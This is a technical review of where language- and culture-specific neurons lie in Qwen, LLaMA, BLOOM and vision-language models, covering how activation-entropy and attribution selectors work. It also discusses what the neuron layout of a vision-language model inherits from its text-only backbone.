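# Where concept-specific neurons lie in language and vision-language models, and what is inherited from the text-only backbone

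## Neurons, layers and shared language backbones

Concept-specific neurons are units in a neural network that respond to, or matter for, one group or concept more than others, such as a language, a culture, a subject domain or an emotion. Researchers have looked for them in large language models, which read and write text, and more recently in vision-language models, which also take images. Developers usually make a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to a finished text-only model, called the backbone, and training further. Published studies disagree about the depth at which concept-specific neurons lie in the network. Researchers can also ask whether the layout of these neurons survives the conversion to a vision-language model, and whether models with a common backbone keep a common internal structure.

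"Concept-specific" is a relative term. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) searched three models for neurons more strongly associated with some of 25 cultural groups than with others. They do not claim that any neuron is used only for culture.

### Inside a layer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters, each vector has 3,584 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) describes each layer of the previous Qwen generation as causal attention plus a feed-forward network, and Qwen2.5 keeps that design. Attention moves information between positions, and "causal"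 means that each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The feed-forward network, also called the MLP, processes each position separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads a rescaled copy of it and adds its own result:

r ← r + Attention(norm(r))

r ← r + MLP(norm(r))

The running total r is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. A layer can use what earlier layers have added but not what later layers will add, which is why depth is informative. Layer numbers start at 0. In a 28-layer model, "early" means roughly layers 0–8, "middle" 9–18 and "late" 19–27.

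### What counts as a neuron

Noam Shazeer proposed the feed-forward block now in common use, called SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Without constant offsets, it computes

MLP(x) = D [ SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux ], where SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z).

Here x is the rescaled vector that arrives at the block. The gate matrix G and the up matrix U each turn x into a longer list of numbers (18,944 in Qwen2.5-7B), ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry, and the down matrix D brings the result back to 3,584 entries. *QuLoC* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, gives the same formula for Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 models, so the definition that follows applies to more than one generation.

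A neuron is one entry of the long list in the middle. Let gᵢ and uᵢ be the i-th rows of G and U, and dᵢ the i-th column of D. The formula is then a plain sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ SiLU(gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x) · dᵢ

Each neuron computes two values from the input, one using gᵢ and one using uᵢ, and adds its output direction dᵢ to the residual stream, scaled by their product. Because the order of a sum doesn't matter, applying the same reordering to the rows of G and U and the columns of D renumbers a layer's neurons without changing the model's behavior. A neuron's number is therefore meaningful only within one model and the models further trained from it.

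Studies that count activations usually treat a neuron as "firing" on a token when its activation is above zero. SiLU multiplies z by its sigmoid, which is between 0 and 1, so SiLU(z) has the same sign as z. For clearly positive z, it is close to z: SiLU(2) is about 1.76. For negative z, it never drops below about −0.28, then returns towards zero as z falls further, so SiLU(−5) is about −0.03. Zero therefore separates the open side of the gate from the nearly closed side. Zhao and colleagues use this threshold to calculate each neuron's firing rate, the share of tokens on which it fires.

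The activation they record is SiLU(gᵢ·x) alone, the gate half of the product. A neuron with a gate input of 2 and an up reading of 0.01 fires but contributes only 0.018 times its output direction, while one with a gate input of −1 and an up reading of −10 does not fire but contributes 2.7 times its direction. Cases this lopsided may be rare, but they show why selectors (the rules that score neurons and pick the concept-specific ones) can disagree about the same model. Activation entropy measures how firing spreads over groups, while attribution scores estimate each neuron's contribution to the answer. Ablation, which means setting chosen neurons to zero while the model runs, avoids the ambiguity because zeroing the gate half makes the whole product zero, so the neuron adds nothing.

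### How many neurons there are

The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 28 layers for the 7B model. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text-editing models that takes Qwen2.5-7B as a reference point, lists the same 28 layers and a feed-forward width of 18,944. That makes

28 × 18,944 = 530,432 neurons.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also counts neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the feed-forward width, which gives 2,365,440 for the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B. Each neuron in the 7B model has 3 × 3,584 = 10,752 weights, so the feed-forward blocks hold about 5.7 billion parameters, most of the model's total. The neuron count excludes attention units, so totals and percentages are not directly comparable with those from studies that include them.

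The count also assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every neuron. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks in a layer, so a neuron can be inactive because the model routed the token to other blocks.

Zhao and colleagues keep the top 1% of neurons for each culture, which is about 5,304 in a model of this size. A depth profile counts the selected neurons in each layer, in order from first to last. If the 5,304 were spread evenly over 28 layers, each layer would have about 189. With random selection, the count would typically vary by about 13, so 250 selected neurons in one layer is already clearly more than chance would predict, and 600 is far more. A peak in the profile shows where many neurons pass a given selector's test, but the layers with the most selected neurons may not be the ones where removing them does the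 most damage.

### From text model to vision-language model

A typical vision-language model consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language backbone. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one such model in detail. Its encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The connector, called a merger in the report, joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small two-layer network, which outputs a vector of the same length as the backbone's word vectors. An image of 448 by 448 pixels thus yields 1,024 patches and, after merging, 256 vectors of 3,584 entries. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), a paper on how such models use visual representations of text, the backbone receives these vectors in its context like any other token embeddings.

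The backbone uses the same 530,432 neurons to process image and text positions. The image encoder has its own feed-forward units, but Zhao and colleagues record only the backbone.

The backbone also contains nearly all of the model's parameters. The developers' release page for LLaVA-NeXT, a widely used open family, lists 303.5 million parameters for the encoder of the 7B version, 21 million for the connector and 6.74 billion for the language model (LLaVA, 2024). Some models use a different design. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) covers six models with the three-part design and one, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, in which text positions get image information through cross-attention, a second kind of attention applied to the encoder's output.

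Training usually has two stages, an approach that dates from the first LLaVA model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a single matrix as the connector, mapping image features into the space of word vectors. In the first stage they trained only this matrix, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. In the second they kept the encoder frozen and trained the matrix and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. Later developers often train the encoder too. In LLaVA-NeXT, the second stage updates the full model on 760,000 samples.

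The first training stage does not change the backbone's weights, so after it the model processes plain text exactly as the original language model does, with the same activation in every neuron. Any change in where concept-specific neurons for text lie must come from the second stage.

Qwen2.5-VL departs from the recipe in the order and scale of its training. Its developers first trained only the image encoder, on 1.5 trillion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition. They then unfroze all the weights and trained the model on another 2 trillion tokens of mixed material, followed by 0.6 trillion with longer inputs and video. The backbone was therefore trained on about 2.6 trillion more tokens, after the 18 trillion tokens of text used to pre-train Qwen2.5. If multimodal training rearranges neurons, the effect should be more likely to appear here than in a model tuned on fewer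 than a million samples.

The Qwen team also changed the backbone's position encoding to represent height, width and time. For pure text, the new scheme is equivalent to the old one, so researchers can run identical sentences through the text-only model and the vision-language model built from it, and attribute the differences to the weights.

### Which model descends from which

Zhao and colleagues compare three vision-language models, each built on a different language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B. Its developers refer to "pre-trained" Qwen2.5 weights, which could mean either the base model or the instruction-tuned version. Pangea-7B is a multilingual model for 39 languages. Yue, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pangea*, built it on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an older instruction-tuned model from Alibaba. They trained the connector on 558,000 samples and then the full model on 6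 million. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B belongs to the LLaVA-NeXT family, and its model card lists Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the language model it was built on. *Mistral 7B* (2023) gives the dimensions of the Mistral 7B models.

| Vision-language model | Backbone | Layers | Units per layer | Neurons | 1% selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18,944 | 530,432 | about 5,304 |
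| Pangea-7B | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 28 | 18,944 | 530,432 | about 5,304 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | about 4,588 |

Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the backbones in the first two rows, have the same shape, but the Qwen team pre-trained them on different data (7 trillion and 18 trillion tokens, respectively). Their equal dimensions give no reason to expect neuron 4,000 of layer 10 to have the same function in both. A similar depth profile in Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea might reflect their common architecture or similar training text, and would not by itself be evidence that they inherited it from their backbones. It is cleaner to compare a vision-language model with its own backbone, or with another model built on the same backbone.

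### Three senses of inheritance

A vision-language model can inherit concept-specific neurons from its text-only backbone in three senses. Inheritance of profile means that the same layers contain many of these neurons. Inheritance of units means that the selector picks neurons with the same indices in both models. Inheritance of function means that the neurons, or the residual-stream directions they contribute to, still serve the same purpose.

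Two models can have the same depth profile, meaning the same number of selected neurons in each layer, without sharing any of those neurons. In an invented example, a text model has three layers of 100 neurons, and a selector picks six for Brazilian culture: neuron 12 in layer 0, neurons 5, 40, 77 and 81 in layer 1, and neuron 30 in layer 2. Its depth profile is (1, 4, 1). In the vision-language model built from it, the same selector picks neuron 63 in layer 0, neurons 8, 22, 59 and 90 in layer 1, and neuron 71 in layer 2. The profile is again (1, 4, 1), so a chart of counts per layer would show identical curves, although the two selections have no neurons in common.

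A neuron selected in both models may also function differently in each. Neuron 40 might pass the selector's test in both, but removing it might make the parent lose several correct answers about Brazil and the descendant lose none. Or it might fall just below the cut-off in the descendant and still matter there. Only an intervention, such as ablating the parent's neurons in the descendant, can show whether they have the same function in both models.

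Overlap between two sets of neurons should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how the neurons are spread across layers. Two independent random selections of 5,304 neurons from 530,432 would share about 53, or 1%. If both selections fell entirely within the same two layers, they would share about 743 by chance, or 14%. An observed overlap of 14% could therefore be strong evidence that the same neurons persist, or it could show only that both selections favor the same layers. To separate these cases, the random baseline should draw as many neurons from each layer as the real selection does.

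The distinction matters in practice because researchers often do their detailed work on text models and want the results to hold for the multimodal models built from them. A general finding, such as "culture neurons concentrate in the middle layers", carries over if the layer profile does. An edit that switches off particular neurons carries over only if those neurons keep the same function. A monitor that tracks one direction in the residual stream for signs of some behaviour can still work if the neurons are reshuffled, provided the direction keeps its meaning. Sparse autoencoders are suited to testing this because they break a layer's activity into learned directions.

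Performance on text is only weak evidence of continuity between a vision-language model and its backbone, because a model can keep an ability while using different neurons for it. Yue and colleagues tested Pangea and its backbone on the same text-only benchmarks. The multilingual average barely changed, from 54.5 for the backbone to 54.3 for Pangea. The English average rose from 66.6 to 72.8, largely because English scores on a set of mathematics problems rose from 48.8 to 82.0, a gain the developers attribute to mathematical instructions in the new training data. Most abilities were preserved, though multilingual question answering fell from 71.2 to 66.0 on one test.

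Palacios and colleagues address the internal question more directly. They argue that the second training stage mainly connects image features to the backbone's existing semantic layers, in the middle of the network. If that is right, the functions of those layers have a fair chance of carrying over to the vision-language model. However, their measurements cover whole layers and the vectors passing through them, so they don't show whether individual neurons keep their roles.

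## Where activation counts place language and culture neurons in language models

*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), the method used to select neurons in many depth profiles of language neurons. LAPE scores a neuron by how often it fires in each language, not by the size of its activation or its effect on the output. Researchers have since applied it to newer models and, under the name CAPE, to cultures. The resulting profiles have two main shapes: some models have many language neurons at both ends of the network, and others have them almost only in the later layers.

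### How activation entropy selects neurons

The researcher first runs the model on text in one language at a time. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, for English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. For each neuron and each language k they recorded the firing rate pₖ. They then divided each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates, so that the shares add up to 1, and calculated the Shannon entropy of those shares:

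qₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

H = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

Entropy is 0 for a neuron that fires in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, when a neuron fires equally often in all of them.

Suppose a neuron fires on 40% of tokens in one language and on 2% in each of three others. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.46, gives one share of 0.87 and three of 0.043. The large share contributes about 0.12 to the entropy and each small one about 0.136, for a total of about 0.53. The maximum for four languages is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the neuron is fairly specific.

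Dividing by the sum discards the overall level of activity, so a neuron with rates a hundred times smaller also scores 0.53, although it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to reach the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, this threshold is 0.515, so the neuron in the example would fail. A neuron with rates of 0.80, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04 has the same entropy and would pass. Among the neurons that meet the threshold, the selector keeps those with the lowest entropy, about 1% of the model's total.

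A selected neuron counts for every language in which its activation rate exceeds the threshold. For example, a neuron with rates of 0.60 in Chinese, 0.60 in Japanese and 0.02 in each of two other languages has an entropy of 0.84. If that is low enough for the neuron to be selected, it counts for both Chinese and Japanese. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the neurons for these two languages overlap, probably because the languages share characters.

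The threshold can also affect the depth profile, because using the same threshold for the whole model favors layers in which neurons fire often. A layer with many selective neurons that rarely fire would add few to the count.

To check that the selected neurons matter, Tang and colleagues set them to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing LLaMA-2-70B's Chinese neurons lowered its score on Chinese questions from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons left it at 4.18. Zeroing the Chinese neurons also lowered the French score from 4.19 to 3.56.

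### Both ends of LLaMA-2, one end of BLOOM

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language neurons in the 80 layers of LLaMA-2-70B, and they describe the distribution across layers as a skewed U. The second layer has about 7,000, the fifth to the 47th have only about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. These layer totals add up the counts for seven languages, so they include neurons shared between languages more than once. With the same counting, an even spread would put about 430 in each layer.

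The researchers also published counts for two smaller LLaMA-2 models and for BLOOM-7B, an openly developed multilingual model. Adding up these counts by thirds of the network gives the following shares:

| Model | Layers | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | 29% | 17% | 54% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 31% | 25% | 43% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 80 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
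| BLOOM-7B | 30 | 0.2% | 1% | 99% |

Even in LLaMA-2, the last third of the layers has the largest share of the counts. The early peak is high but narrow, and in the 7B model the first layer alone accounts for 1,144 of the 1,470 counts in the first third. In the later layers of the 70B model, the count climbs to 762 in the 60th layer, falls by about half over the next ten, and then rises steeply to the end.

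BLOOM has no early peak. Its first ten layers contain ten of its 6,070 counts, and its last three contain 4,407. Nearly half of the total comes from Indonesian, which makes up 1.39% of BLOOM's training text, so a profile pooled over languages can largely reflect one of them. In LLaMA-2-70B, English has 836 neurons, while each of the other languages has roughly 5,000 to 6,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the dominant language of the training data needs fewer dedicated neurons.

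### Later models

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, a family of multilingual models. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, most of the language neurons lie in layers 17–28, with a peak at layers 27–28 and only small bumps around layers 3–4 and 8–9. In the other models, the language neurons also lie mostly in late layers.

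Gurgurov and colleagues compared the neuron counts with results from the "logit lens", which converts the residual stream after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They then used a classifier to identify the language of the predicted words. In Llama-3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, words in the target language appeared mainly in the final layers, about 25–30, which fits the neuron counts. In Aya, the target language was weakly present throughout and strongest near the end.

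They also switched off the neurons of the question's language and added the average activation of another language's neurons. Llama-3.1 then answered in that other language in 42% of cases with the top 1% of neurons and 55% with the top 5%. The neurons between those two cut-offs therefore also affect which language the model writes in.

A follow-up, *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2026), used a 5% cut for twelve languages with less training data, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. Most of the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were again in the upper layers. Training only these neurons improved the model's performance in the target language more than training a random set of the same size. However, the random set was spread evenly over the layers, so part of the advantage could come from training upper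 layers rather than from picking the right neurons within them.

In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) did find an early peak, but in a very different model. They gave ParsBERT, a 12-layer model trained only on Persian, sentences in eight other languages, and found language-specific units mostly in layer 2 and the top layers. These units are entries of the 768-number vector that each layer outputs, not feed-forward neurons, so the counts are not directly comparable with those for LLaMA-2. Most of the units were specific to Japanese, and none were specific to English, French, German or Turkish. Basirat and colleagues suggest that Japanese stands out because its script is so unlike the Persian text used to train the model and its tokenizer.

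In the same study, selective units also appeared near both ends of the model when units were sorted by part of speech, grammatical case or gender instead of language. Case and gender labels partly reveal the language, since only some of the languages have a neuter gender, for example, but part-of-speech labels do so much less. The double peak may therefore reflect how activity varies across ParsBERT's layers more than it reflects language.

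### From language neurons to culture neurons

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the method to culture. Their selector, culture activation probability entropy (CAPE), uses the same formula with cultures in place of languages. They built a collection, MUREL, from 69 public datasets, with 85.2 million tokens for six cultures: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. Its topics include proverbs, idioms, values, social norms, literature, dialects and politeness. They rewrote some of the material as plain statements, for instance turning a German survey question about the importance of family into a sentence asserting that family is important.

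Each culture in this design has its own language, so a neuron that responds to German would also look specific to German culture. To separate the two, Namazifard and Galke selected language neurons with LAPE on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, and culture neurons with CAPE on 10 million tokens of MUREL per culture, keeping the lowest-scoring 1% each time. They then removed the German-language neurons from the German-culture set, and did the same for the other five cultures. They called the remaining neurons "pure" culture neurons, which made up 56.7% of the culture neurons on average.

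Subtraction removes only the neurons that pass the language cutoff. A neuron that narrowly misses the lowest 1% for language but narrowly makes it for culture therefore counts as a pure culture neuron, though it may behave almost the same way on both kinds of text. The two corpora also differ in genre, so a neuron that responds to colloquial German or German verse could fire more on MUREL than on Wikipedia without encoding anything about German customs. Texts about German customs written in Chinese, and about Chinese customs written in German, would separate language from culture more cleanly.

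The researchers tested whether the neurons matter by zeroing them in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b and Gemma-3-12b and measuring the change in perplexity on 100,000 held-out tokens per culture. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Zeroing a culture's neurons raised perplexity most on text from that culture and little on text from the others. Zeroing random sets of the same size had a negligible effect. Zeroing only the pure culture neurons produced about 76.3% of the effect of zeroing the full culture set, a figure that Namazifard and Galke report alongside their results for Llama-3.1-8b.

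This is good evidence that the selected neurons help the model predict these particular texts, but weaker evidence about cultural knowledge, because perplexity also rises when a model gets worse at predicting a text's wording or style. The 76.3% also doesn't mean that language accounts for the remaining 23.7%, since the effects of zeroing two groups of neurons need not be additive.

Namazifard and Galke also report that no pure culture neuron is common to all six cultures, and conclude that cultural representations are highly specific. But the selection method almost guarantees this result, because it keeps only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron that fires often in all six cultures has close to the maximum entropy.

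Culture neurons are distributed across layers much like language neurons, with most of both in the upper layers. Pure culture neurons have a similar but sparser distribution. Llama-2-7b is the exception, with a second peak in its first layers, whereas the neurons in Llama-3.1-8b are concentrated only in the upper layers.

### The count for Qwen2.5-7B

Qwen2.5-7B matters more than the other three models for the question of inheritance, because it is the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its result is also the least secure. Namazifard and Galke give the total number of neurons selected in each model, and three of the four totals are exactly 1% of the feed-forward neurons:

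| Model | Feed-forward neurons | 1% | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 352,256 | 3,523 | 3,523 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 458,752 | 4,588 | 4,588 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 737,280 | 7,373 | 7,373 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 530,432 | 5,304 | 1,004 |

The paper's appendix shows where the last figure comes from. It lists Qwen2.5-7B as having 28 layers and 100,352 neurons, which is 3,584 per layer. But 3,584 is the length of the model's residual-stream vector, not the number of neurons in a layer.

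The mistake could have arisen in several ways. The researchers may have ranked all 530,432 neurons and kept only 1,004, which is 0.19% rather than 1%. The result would still be a valid profile of the most selective neurons. They may instead have examined only 3,584 neurons per layer, less than a fifth of the total, and the profile might still be valid if the omitted neurons resemble the rest. Or they may have recorded entries of the residual stream, in which case the profile doesn't describe neurons in the sense used for the other models.

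The paper shows the layer profile of Qwen2.5-7B only as a plot, without counts. It describes upper-layer concentration as the general pattern and names only Llama-2-7b as having a second peak, so the selected units in Qwen2.5-7B probably lie mostly in later layers. Finding the exact peak, or comparing the model layer by layer with Qwen2.5-VL, would require a new count over all 530,432 neurons.

### What separates the two profiles

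The size of the cut does not explain why some models have an early peak and others don't. Tang and colleagues found both shapes with a 1% cut, in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. Namazifard and Galke also found both with a 1% cut, using the same texts for every model. The profile of Llama-3.1 stayed mostly late at a cut of 5%. Model generation does not explain the difference either, because BLOOM came out in 2022, a year before LLaMA-2.

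An explanation based on multilingual training fits more of the evidence. LLaMA-2's training text is 89.7% English and 0.63% in the six other languages Tang and colleagues studied, while BLOOM's is 33.7% English and 18.1% Chinese. ParsBERT, trained only on Persian, shows the same pattern as LLaMA-2. Namazifard and Galke also contrast LLaMA-2, which they treat as monolingual, with the multilingual models.

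Llama-3.1 has a late profile even though, according to Gurgurov and colleagues, only about 5% of its training data is not in English. A balanced mix of languages is therefore evidently not necessary for a late profile. The total amount of non-English text might matter more than its share, since Llama-3.1 had a much larger training corpus than LLaMA-2.

Vocabulary size may also affect where language neurons lie. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1 about 128,000 and BLOOM about 250,000. A small vocabulary breaks words in many languages into short fragments, sometimes single bytes, which the first layers must combine before the model can treat them as words. Neurons that do this would likely be specific to a language or script. ParsBERT's Persian tokenizer has a similar problem with foreign scripts. This explanation is speculative. Researchers could test it by training small models on the same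 text with different vocabularies, and others with the same vocabulary on different mixes of languages.

The early-and-late pattern has so far been shown only for particular models, but *NeuronMoE* (2026), a method for adding languages to a model, cites it as general. The method adds more capacity to layers with more language neurons, so a layer with 342 would receive more than a layer with 7. It needs a count from the model being extended, because a plan based on LLaMA-2's profile would put capacity in the wrong layers of BLOOM.

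### What firing rates leave out

LAPE's reliance on firing rates also limits which neurons it can find. If a neuron fires on every token in all languages, but five times as strongly in French, its firing rates are equal, so its entropy is at the maximum and LAPE rejects it. LAPE can also miss a neuron whose activation is negative in every language but has a distinct range in English.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a selector that compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language, including negative values. It picks neurons whose distribution for one language or a small group of languages differs from the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, it assigned 2,972 neurons to single languages, while LAPE assigned 4,587. Only 989 neurons were in both sets.

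The researchers compared the two selectors by replacing each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. On Wikipedia text, replacing the new selector's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as replacing LAPE's. The gap was widest for English, where replacing LAPE's neurons caused no measurable damage and replacing the new selector's caused a large loss. Between 63% and 72% of the newly found English neurons had a negative average activation on English text, so counting positive activations would miss them.

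A control experiment shows that the choice of layers doesn't explain the result. The researchers drew random neurons, matching the number of selected neurons in each layer, and shifted their activations by comparable amounts. On average, this caused about 1% as much damage as shifting the selected neurons. The comparison of trained and random sets by Gurgurov and colleagues lacks this kind of layer-matched baseline.

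When the researchers applied LAPE to the product of the gate and up values, it lost most of its ability to find neurons whose removal affects one language but not others. This product is positive about half the time in every language, so its sign carries little information. LAPE's depth profiles therefore describe gate behavior. A selector based on full distributions shares only 989 neurons with LAPE, so it could produce a different profile for the same model.

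### The shared-space explanation

Tang and colleagues explain the U shape by proposing that the first layers convert text from different languages into a shared representation of its meaning, the middle layers work on that representation, and the last layers convert the result back into words of a particular language. Only the two conversions would require language-specific neurons.

As support, they gave LLaMA-2-70B the same questions in several languages and compared the average vectors of the translations at each layer. The similarity rose quickly in the first layers, peaked and then declined, roughly the opposite of the pattern in the neuron counts. This is suggestive, but vectors in the middle layers might be similar whatever the sentences mean. Comparing translations with unrelated sentences would show how much of the similarity comes from shared meaning.

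Some further support comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) applied a version of LAPE to about two million learned features in Llama 3.2 1B. They found 540 features specific to one of 15 languages, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features common to nine or more languages lay mostly in the early and middle layers. This pattern fits their interpretation that the model works with shared representations first and produces language-specific output later.

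It doesn't support the first step of the account, however. If converting text into a shared representation takes many language-specific neurons, BLOOM and Llama-3.1 should also have an early peak, but they handle many languages without one. In these models, the conversion might happen in attention, in the word vectors, in neurons that serve several languages, or in neurons that LAPE can't detect. The evidence for the late conversion into words is stronger, because every profile described above has many language neurons in the later layers and the logit lens shows the output language emerging there.

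The neurons that LAPE selects also depend on the writing system. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, transliterated sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters and ran LAPE on both versions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two versions selected almost entirely different neurons. The share of all selected neurons that appeared in both sets peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16. The neurons selected for transliterated text also had almost no overlap with those selected for English. Shuffling the words within sentences changed the selection much less.

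Verma and colleagues found the same separation in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate transliterated text reasonably well. Many "language neurons" therefore seem to respond to script or spelling. The researchers conclude that models do not converge on a fully unified representation. Their overlap measure alone is not enough to establish this, because LAPE excludes neurons that respond similarly to all the inputs. The roughly 99% of neurons it leaves out could contain a shared representation.

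A more direct test would be to ablate the early and late language neurons separately and vary the languages of the question and answer. The early Chinese neurons of LLaMA-2 may convert Chinese text into a shared representation, and the late ones may convert that representation into Chinese words. If so, removing the early group should impair English answers to Chinese questions but leave Chinese answers to English questions mostly intact, and removing the late group should do the reverse. Tang and colleagues zeroed each language's neurons as one set, so their experiments cannot distinguish the two roles.

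To test the middle layers, researchers could also run a model on a French sentence, copy its middle-layer vectors into a run on an unrelated English sentence, and let the remaining layers finish. If the middle layers hold a representation shared across languages and the late layers determine the output language, the output should have the French sentence's meaning, and activating the late English neurons should make the model express that meaning in English. Repeating the experiment in BLOOM would show whether a model without an early peak also has a shared representation.

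## Where attribution to the answer places culture neurons in language models

Attribution scores estimate how much a neuron affects whether the model answers a question correctly. A neuron can fire mostly on Chinese text without affecting answers to questions about China. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) used attribution scores to select culture neurons in six models and found most of them in early to middle feed-forward layers, whereas work using activation entropy had found them mostly in upper layers. They also ran the entropy method on one of the six models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, and the two methods again selected neurons in different layers.

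### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

Ablation measures a neuron's influence directly, but Yamamoto and colleagues count more than 1.1 million units in Gemma 3 12B, and zeroing them one at a time would take that many runs for every question. An attribution score estimates all these results from one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient ∂P/∂n, the rate at which the probability P of the correct answer changes with the neuron's activation n. The score is

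s = n · ∂P/∂n ≈ P(n unchanged) − P(n = 0)

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.05, its score is 0.10, so zeroing the neuron should lower P by about 0.10, for example from 0.70 to 0.60.

This first-order estimate assumes that the slope of P at the current activation stays constant as the activation goes to zero. It fails when the slope changes along the way, for instance because the model is already almost certain. Suppose the log-odds of the correct answer are 6, and one neuron contributes 4 of that. P is then 0.998 and hardly responds to small changes, so the neuron scores only about 0.01. Without the neuron, the log-odds would be 2 and P would be 0.88, a loss of about 0.12.

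The gate function can also distort the estimate. Yamamoto and colleagues define a neuron's activation as the gate input gᵢ·x, before the nonlinear function. If that input is −5, SiLU returns about −0.03, so zeroing the neuron removes almost nothing. Multiplying −5 by the slope of SiLU at that point gives +0.13, which is four times too large and has the wrong sign.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two more careful methods. Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between a baseline and the actual activation. RelP takes a single gradient but treats parts of the nonlinear functions as constants at their current values. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP did better in almost all settings, and about 200 neurons were enough to account for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form.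 Yamamoto and colleagues use the plain product of activation and gradient, so their scores are more exposed to these errors. Their evidence that the selected neurons matter comes from ablating them afterwards.

### Separating culture from the rest of the task

The questions come from BLEnD, a collection about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. One is about a common snack for preschool children in the UK, with a cookie, an egg, fruit and jelly as the options. Yamamoto and colleagues selected neurons using 12,701 multiple-choice items about food, work and sport. They then measured the effect of ablating those neurons on 10,331 items about education, family, and holidays and leisure, so ablating a neuron that helps only with the selection topics would not lower the test score.

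A neuron's score for each item is its highest score across all tokens. Its total score is the sum over all items, with more weight given to items on which the model assigned a high probability to the correct answer. The rationale is that confident correct answers are more informative, but on these same items a nearly flat probability curve can hide a neuron's influence.

Many neurons help answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. To exclude them, the researchers made a control set with the same answer options and formatting instructions but no question, and subtracted each neuron's control score. Without this step, zeroing the selected neurons in Gemma 3 12B did more damage to the model's general abilities. Its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 79.7% to 70.1%, compared with 75.1% when the control was used.

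Other neurons might respond only to the name of a country, so a second control uses short passages that mention a country, each with a question whose answer is that country, such as where someone took an internship. The researchers removed the 1% of neurons with the highest scores on these items. The published thresholds and totals imply that this filter removed about 70 neurons in Gemma 3 12B and about 700 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, zeroing the neurons selected without the filter cut accuracy on the country-name questions from 100% to 0%, while zeroing those selected with it left accuracy at 96%.

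The remaining neurons are "culture-general" and contribute to questions about many cultures. Yamamoto and colleagues also score the query, key and value vectors in attention, and they select the top 1% of feed-forward neurons and the top 0.2% of attention units.

For single countries, they used the top 0.3% of all units and added a filter based on the z-score:

z = (score for the country − mean over 16 countries) / standard deviation over 16 countries

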